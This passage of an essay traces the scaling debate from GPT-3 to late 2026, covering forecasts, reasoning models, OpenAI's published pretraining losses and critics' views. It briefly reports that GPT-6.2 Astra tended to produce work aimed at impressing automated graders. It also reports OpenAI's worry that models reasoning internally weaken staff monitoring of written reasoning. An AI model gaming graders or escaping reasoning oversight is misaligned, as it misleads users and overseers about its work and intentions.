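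A third piece of evidence in the essay arguably supports scaling. Researchers trained small image networks to predict Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by simple fixed rules. Even with a million training examples, the smallest network that could represent the rules failed to learn to predict two steps ahead. Networks with many more parameters than necessary did better. A small network may therefore fail to learn a rule it is large enough to represent, and adding parameters can make the rule easier to learn.

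Brown and colleagues themselves warned in the GPT-3 paper that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add something else. They noted that next-token prediction gives every token equal weight, although some matter much more than others. They also argued that a useful assistant should pursue goals and not only predict, and that a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. GPT-3 also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

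They suggested adding goals learned from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and training on images as well as text. Researchers were already working on all three in 2020. The warning is therefore strong evidence against the most extreme claim, that bigger text predictors would be enough on their own, but much weaker evidence that AGI needs many ideas that nobody had thought of yet.

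### The overhang argument

In July 2020, Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang* that AI was in a technological overhang, meaning that people could already build something far more capable than anything they had built, but had not realised it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute and another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on capital investment. Any of them could afford $1 billion or more for a model 100 times larger, and Jones expected such projects within months.

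Jones's cost estimate assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and last a year, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. GPT-3 needed 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which would cost $3.6 million. Consumer graphics cards at about $1,000 each might lower the price to $25 per petaflop/s-day, which would reduce GPT-3's compute cost to about $91,000. Jones doubted that anyone could reach such efficiency but used the figure as a lower bound.

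Jones then looked for obstacles other than money:

- **Text.** A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that.
- **Chips.** GPT-3 used about 1% of one quarter's data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main supplier, so several companies each attempting a hundredfold increase could exhaust the supply.
- **Networking.** Connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500, and solving it might take longer than a few months.
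- **Running costs.** Output from a model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer.

None of these obstacles seemed decisive. Gwern agreed that the money and hardware were available but predicted no arms race, because the large laboratories did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

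Gwern's forecast was better for the first two years. Jones later admitted that persuading people with large budgets had been much harder than expected. By spring 2021, Jones thought a tenfold increase within 18 months was still possible but a hundredfold increase very unlikely. Google's PaLM came close to a tenfold increase when it appeared in April 2022, a little over 20 months after Jones's post. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* gives PaLM's size as 540 billion parameters and its training text as 780 billion tokens, which implies about eight times GPT-3's compute.

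OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 70 times GPT-3's, and Altman said it cost more than $100 million. Jones therefore overestimated the price but was roughly right that a hundredfold increase was affordable. The increase still took almost three years, which is a problem for any forecast that assumes people will build whatever they can afford.

Jones had also assumed that GPT-3 was the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value". About 18 months later, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* found no company making a profit from the model. Microsoft's first product to use it, which turned plain English into spreadsheet-like formulas, arrived only in June 2021. Without visible profits, executives who doubted the scaling hypothesis had little reason to spend $1 billion testing it.

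In May 2022, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals rushed to release their own chatbots. Gwern has since called this forecast "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay. The arms race that Gwern had doubted in 2020 began only after a popular product had shown that there was demand.

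Other predictions in the 2022 essay had mixed results. Gwern expected video generation to become mainly a matter of engineering and more compute, and developers soon produced convincing video. Gwern also expected the largest image models to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. In a 2025 note, Gwern called that claim unproven, partly because researchers had turned to smaller models.

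### From test scores and brain size to dates

The scaling hypothesis doesn't include a date for general intelligence. To predict one, forecasters had to estimate how much scale would be enough, and they based their estimates on benchmark scores and the human brain.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the scores of the eight GPT-3 models to project those of larger ones. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same amount of text, which wasted compute on the small ones, so he plotted scores against loss instead of size. He then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute each loss would require. He rescaled the scores so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant the best possible result.

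Scores on most kinds of test improved at similar rates. Finnveden extended these trends with straight lines, which he thought would be too optimistic near the maximum score, and with S-shaped curves, which he thought would more likely be too pessimistic. Only the larger models had made progress on arithmetic, unscrambling words and the inference test ANLI, and straight lines did not fit those scores.

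Finnveden expected that a model able to do nearly all of these tests from a few examples could automate much customer service, routine office work and simple programming. He did not think such a model would amount to AGI, and expected it to still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later tested this kind of forecast. It fitted S-shaped curves to average benchmark scores and predicted scores at ten times the compute with a mean error of 6 percentage points. The error grew for predictions further ahead in compute, and sudden improvements were hard to predict when all the available models did badly. Averages hide irregular results on individual tasks, so this finding is compatible with the failures Lourie and colleagues found.

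In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train a network that could match people at a task. Her main model uses the human brain as a guide to how many parameters the network would need. It then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training examples the network would need, and multiplies that number by the compute per example.

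The compute per example depends on what Cotra calls the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. For next-token prediction, the horizon is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. If it takes an eight-hour working day to find out whether a strategy has worked, the horizon is about 115,000 times longer, and training with the same number of parameters and examples takes about 115,000 times more compute.

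GPT-3's relevance therefore depends largely on the horizon length. If a model can learn planning and research mainly from short predictions, the compute needed to train AGI could be fairly close to what GPT-3 used. If it must learn them from tasks that last for days, a model could match people at everything GPT-3 was trained to do, and AGI could still require many orders of magnitude more compute. Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea. But his projections reached near-perfect scores at about the number of parameters in Cotra's median estimate, and he took this as some support for her model.

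### How the forecasts moved

The table shows the date by which each forecaster or group expected a 50% chance of advanced AI. Irpan defines this as a system that can do at least 95% of economically valuable work, and Cotra defines it as AI that transforms the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The surveys asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

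| Forecast | Made in | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 2015 | 2050 |
| Irpan | August 2020 | 2045 |
| Irpan | January 2024 | 2045 |
| Cotra | 2020 | about 2050 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | about 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |

GPT-3 was only one cause of Irpan's 2020 revision, and Irpan wrote that it did not justify a radical change on its own. The revision also partly corrected the 2015 forecast, which had put only five years between the 10% and 50% dates and now looked overconfident. Irpan had also expected progress to depend on people labelling data, since a model ten times larger might need between 4 and 50 times as many examples. GPT-3 weakened that concern by learning from unlabelled text. Irpan's main remaining worry was that learning without labels might work much less well outside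 language.

Irpan's later revision is easier to attribute to scaling. According to Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), a summary of Irpan's post, he raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25% and now gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2028. His dates for a 50% and a 90% chance stayed the same. The summary attributes the change mainly to his growing belief in the scaling hypothesis. By then, more than three years after GPT-3, Irpan had also seen its successors.

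Cotra's estimate became ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT. She attributed most of the change to thinking and talking about the question more, "rather than updates from events in the world", which suggests that GPT-3 was not the main cause. Her original model also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated about eight months for language models. If the faster rate holds for AGI, the model gives earlier dates without any change to its assumptions about scaling, though Whitfill's criticism leaves the true rate uncertain.

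The surveys give little sign that GPT-3 changed the views of AI researchers in general. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the group repeated it in the summer of 2022. The 50% date moved by only one year in the six years between them, a period that included GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the date then moved by 13 years in little more than one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This timing suggests that most researchers responded to systems they could use themselves rather than to scaling curves, but the surveys did not test the cause.

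The wording of the question also affects the answers more than any of these events did. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. This should follow fairly soon after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but its 50% date was 2116, nearly 70 years after the 50% date for doing every task. Researchers' answers are therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than of when AGI will arrive.

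None of the 50% dates in the table has passed, and Irpan's first 10% date is still two years away. Even then, a single outcome could hardly confirm or refute a 10% forecast.

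## Whether the gains continued after GPT-3

The models that followed GPT-3 kept getting better, but between 2023 and 2025 most of the visible improvement came from new kinds of post-training, while the loss of OpenAI's models fell only slightly. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again.

### GPT-4 and the reports of a slowdown

GPT-4, trained in 2023 with an estimated 70 times GPT-3's compute, scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored 70.0%. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of human candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

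OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The company also forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

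OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, design or training text, so outsiders could not work out how much of the gain came from each. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year, and no later model has led for even a third as long.

By November 2024, people in the industry were describing a slowdown. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall". The reports gave neither losses nor compute, so readers could not tell whether pretraining had reached a plateau or whether loss was still falling steadily with compute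 but further gains had become expensive.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI had already begun to use a different method, and in September 2024 it previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

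The written steps also let the model do more computation. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 trillion operations for a ten-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs a thousand times as many operations with no added parameters. The model can also use the extra text to check its work. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a 20-step problem 36% of the time. If it catches and corrects half its errors, that rises to 60%.

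Both the reinforcement learning and the length of the reasoning can be scaled up. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation spent on each. The reinforcement-learning curve was about half as steep, so a gain that took 100 times more computation per answer took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Returns diminish as they do in pretraining, but neither kind of scaling makes the model larger. Long reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for pretraining only once.

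The Chinese company DeepSeek published results for the same network before and after reinforcement learning, so the effect of that training can be measured cleanly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that turning its base model into R1 cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training the base model. At those prices, a developer in 2025 could expect far more from an extra dollar spent on post-training than on pretraining, which was a reason to neglect pretraining for a while even if it still worked.

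DeepSeek's results also show that the pretrained model matters. When the company applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller, 32-billion-parameter base model, accuracy reached only 47%. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models did much better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models solved more problems when each had hundreds. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. In *ProRL* (2025), however, researchers at Nvidia trained for longer, and their model solved some problems that the base model never did.

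### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model yet, and Karpathy estimated its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. Altman warned users that it was not a reasoning model and would not top the benchmarks. At launch, OpenAI published figures comparing it with GPT-4o, the standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model.

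| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, so the larger model did bring gains. But o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5 on the three tests where working through a problem helps most, while GPT-4.5 stayed ahead on the test that depends most on broad knowledge. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $4.40 for o3-mini. It did not publish the size of either model, but given the prices, GPT-4.5 was almost certainly larger.

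Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from comparing unequal increases in compute. Compute grew 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is equivalent to 1.85 tenfold increases. On a steady curve, a single tenfold increase should therefore bring only a little over half as much improvement. Users who expected the same improvement again would have been disappointed even if the trend had held. Still, GPT-4.5 was too expensive for what it did. OpenAI withdrew it from its programming interface in July 2025, saying that the newer GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks for much less money.

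Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still much more capable, because it could reason. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 150.0 for GPT-5, or about 11 points a year, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures and traced the acceleration to reasoning models.

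In another comparison, Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It measured each step with the tests that mattered at the time, so the results cannot show which step was larger. Models kept getting more capable although, as far as outsiders could tell, they had stopped getting larger.

### The losses OpenAI published

Until late 2026, nobody outside the large laboratories could check whether the gains from pretraining had continued. On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a chart of its models' losses since GPT-3.5. The company measured the losses on files of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 transcribed the values in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026). Where two models share a row, the chart gives them a single value.

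| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
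| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | unreleased model | 0.732 |

GPT-3.5's loss of 0.986 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 2.1. The difference multiplies with each token, so on an average stretch of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual text a probability about 6 billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does. All these losses are far below those of GPT-3 on web text because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data makes code prediction a poor guide to their general abilities.

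The loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.025 in the 33 months to GPT-5.2. In the next 11 months it fell by 0.127, about 15 times as fast as in the previous 33.

GPT-4o and o1 share a row because they have the same loss, yet GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the AIME problems and o1 solved about three quarters. That whole difference came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and longer answers. GPT-4.1 and o3 are another such pair. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes from the chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

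The flat stretch in this chart does not necessarily mean that pretraining had reached a plateau, because the horizontal axis is time, not an input such as compute. GPT-4.5, released in the middle of that stretch, used more compute than the models released around it and had clearly lower loss. A year passed before OpenAI released another model with a loss as low. Most likely, larger pretraining runs still worked, and OpenAI had chosen to sell cheaper models and improve them in other ways.

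Hardware may explain some of the timing. Running a model with several trillion parameters for many users requires large groups of closely connected chips, each group with enough memory to hold the model. According to outside estimates in late 2025, Google and Anthropic had only just acquired enough of these groups, and OpenAI would have to wait until later in 2026. If those estimates are right, some of OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 were small because it could not have served larger ones at a reasonable price.

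Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems automating the work. According to an OpenAI report of 18 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the pretraining staff said that people had come up with every idea they considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, and a few credited it with an important insight.

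### Doubts about the chart

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises it even if the model predicts the text equally well. If, to take a made-up figure, the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 in the old tokens, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.054 instead of 0.009. An error in this direction would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not affect the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

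A second worry is the test data, which *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the dataset is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out. Random error is probably not the main danger, because every model was tested on the same files and the decline in 2026 continued through six released models in a row.

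A change in training text could be more misleading. If recent models trained on much more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on text in general. Raschka mentions that pretraining teams still adjust the share of code in the training mix. Pachocki's reason for leaving out GPT-3 also applies here, though less strongly. A second series of losses on ordinary prose would resolve much of this uncertainty, but OpenAI has not published one.

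Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokenizer. This was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. That a second company can reach such losses makes it less likely that they depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training, though both figures come from the same small collection of code. Suleyman suggested that laboratories with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead, which is the total loss divided by the length of the text in bytes. That length does not depend on the tokenizer. At an assumed four bytes per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would be about 0.27 bits per byte.

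The chart's most serious limitation as evidence about scaling is that it omits training compute. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. Without that, the chart cannot show whether the loss fell in 2026 because OpenAI trained larger models, found better methods and data, or both. The 14 models differ in size, methods and data, whereas GPT-3's designers could vary the size and keep the training method fixed.

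Pachocki points out that nobody knows the floor, the loss that no model can avoid. The size of the recent improvement depends on the floor, so the table shows the fall in avoidable loss, the part above the floor, for several assumed floors.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 44% |

In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If the same rate held for OpenAI's code and the floor were 0.5, the improvement during 2026 would equal the effect of using ten times the compute with unchanged methods. With a floor of 0.3, it would equal the effect of using about four times the compute. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula comes from web text and much smaller models. Either increase would have been within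 OpenAI's budget, so the chart can be explained without any great breakthrough in method.

### What the newest models can do

According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, that model began producing one groundbreaking result after another. On 8 September 2026 the company announced that an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long been unable to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth.

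OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the mechanics of each game, wrote them down as logical rules and invented a shorthand to plan its moves. Critics in 2022 had doubted that a successor of GPT-3 could find rules instead of interpolating between examples, but GPT-6 Astra did so on this kind of task.

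OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also scores 9 points higher on a science benchmark. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, about a quarter of the price of GPT-4.5, and the newer model has a much lower loss.

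Accounts of these successes differ on how much pretraining contributed. Pachocki ties the mathematical results directly to the loss. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and mentions targeted training for professional settings. None of these successes was a test of a pretrained model alone. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents, copies of the model working on the problem together, which is an enormous amount of computation for one answer. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a $19,000 run with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

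Mowshowitz accepts that the models' mathematics improved when the loss reached 0.76 but questions whether the lower loss caused the improvement. Almost everything about the models was improving over the same months, so any two measures would be correlated. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to give the same reinforcement learning to an older base model and test it on the same open problems. DeepSeek's result with the smaller base model suggests that the older one would do worse, though that result came from far easier problems.

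OpenAI published a finding on 10 November that supports Pachocki. As loss falls, models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a better base model seems to do internally some of what earlier ones had to do in text. The finding also worries OpenAI, because its staff read the written reasoning to check for bad intentions.

Low loss does not guarantee a good product. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports that most users reacted negatively to GPT-6.2 Astra. It could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and it tended to produce work that would impress an automated grader. Earlier, GPT-4.1 had replaced GPT-4.5 even though GPT-4.1 had higher loss. In both cases, the difference came from qualities that next-token prediction on company code does not measure.

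### Text, chips and money

Larger pretraining runs need more text as well as more chips. Under the Chinchilla rule, each tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times as many tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through that stock would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. The training would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 1,200 times GPT-4's compute.

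Developers can extend the supply of training text by repeating it or generating more. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as having new text, and that the benefit of further repetition then fades. Models can also write training text themselves, which works best where a program can verify it, as with code and mathematics. Sutskever was referring to human-written text when he told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet.

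Cost also limits scaling at about the same point. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Outside estimates from 2025 suggest that systems drawing 2 gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, could pretrain models with 900 times GPT-4's compute between 2028 and 2030. Going much further would require AI companies with yearly revenue of roughly a trillion dollars. More compute may still improve models beyond that point, but no one could keep increasing it as fast as in the years since GPT-3.

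These limits apply to pretraining with today's methods. A method that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would raise the financial limit tenfold, and one that learned more from each token would raise the limit set by the supply of text. How long the gains last therefore depends partly on research, which reopens a question GPT-3 had seemed to answer, whether larger models are enough without new methods.

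### Where the disagreement stands

In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever divided the history of AI since 2012 into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research, "just with big computers". He agreed that models 100 times larger in scale would be different but doubted that they would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. This was a notable change of emphasis for someone who had helped to lead OpenAI when it built GPT-3. OpenAI attributed its progress in 2026 to long-term research and larger investments in computing, which fits his description fairly well, but his 2024 remark that pretraining had plateaued now looks wrong.

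Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance has become uncertain. Newer small models often outperform much larger old ones, and scaling laws predict pretraining loss far better than they predict useful abilities. She expects more from better data, more computation when models are used, and new ways for models to interact with the world. GPT-4.5's record supports her view, as does GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI says comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at a fifth of the cost. But when a small new model beats a large old one, that shows only that methods have improved. The new methods might still work better with a larger model, and companies continue to train large ones.

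Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta in 2025 to start his own company, rejects text prediction as a route to human-level intelligence. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and understands the physical world far better. He wants networks that learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every detail. Results in mathematical proofs and turn-based games are evidence against the broader claim that systems built on text prediction cannot plan or reason. They don't address his objection about the physical world, since neither task requires handling physical objects.

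The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has held since before GPT-3 that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022, his article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* warned that scaling laws are only observed trends, which may stop holding. In 2025 he called GPT-5 underwhelming. The losses of OpenAI's models have not levelled off, however, and the results of 2026 are very hard to reconcile with the forecast that larger networks would soon stop improving. His case is stronger on reliability, since users often found that GPT-6.2 Astra misread simple requests. Reasoning models also rely on programs that check their answers during training, which brings them closer than GPT-3 to what he recommended.

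People at OpenAI do not think progress will come only from scale either. Altman has said he expects researchers to find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, but he has not said that AGI depends on it.

Pachocki still sees prediction as the main source of ability. In his account, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on a vast amount of data, and then uses prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out what the model has already learned. He concedes that loss does not capture the drastic gains from written reasoning, and that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will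 be. The unreleased model's loss is 0.032 above the top of that range, a smaller gap than the fall in loss between July and September 2026.

For this reason he proposes that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor them. He is most concerned that AI will begin to do for pretraining research what it has just done for mathematics. Simple ideas in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks a model could start finding them in quick succession as early as 2027. Larger models would then produce research ideas as well as use them, and a shortage of human insight would no longer limit progress.
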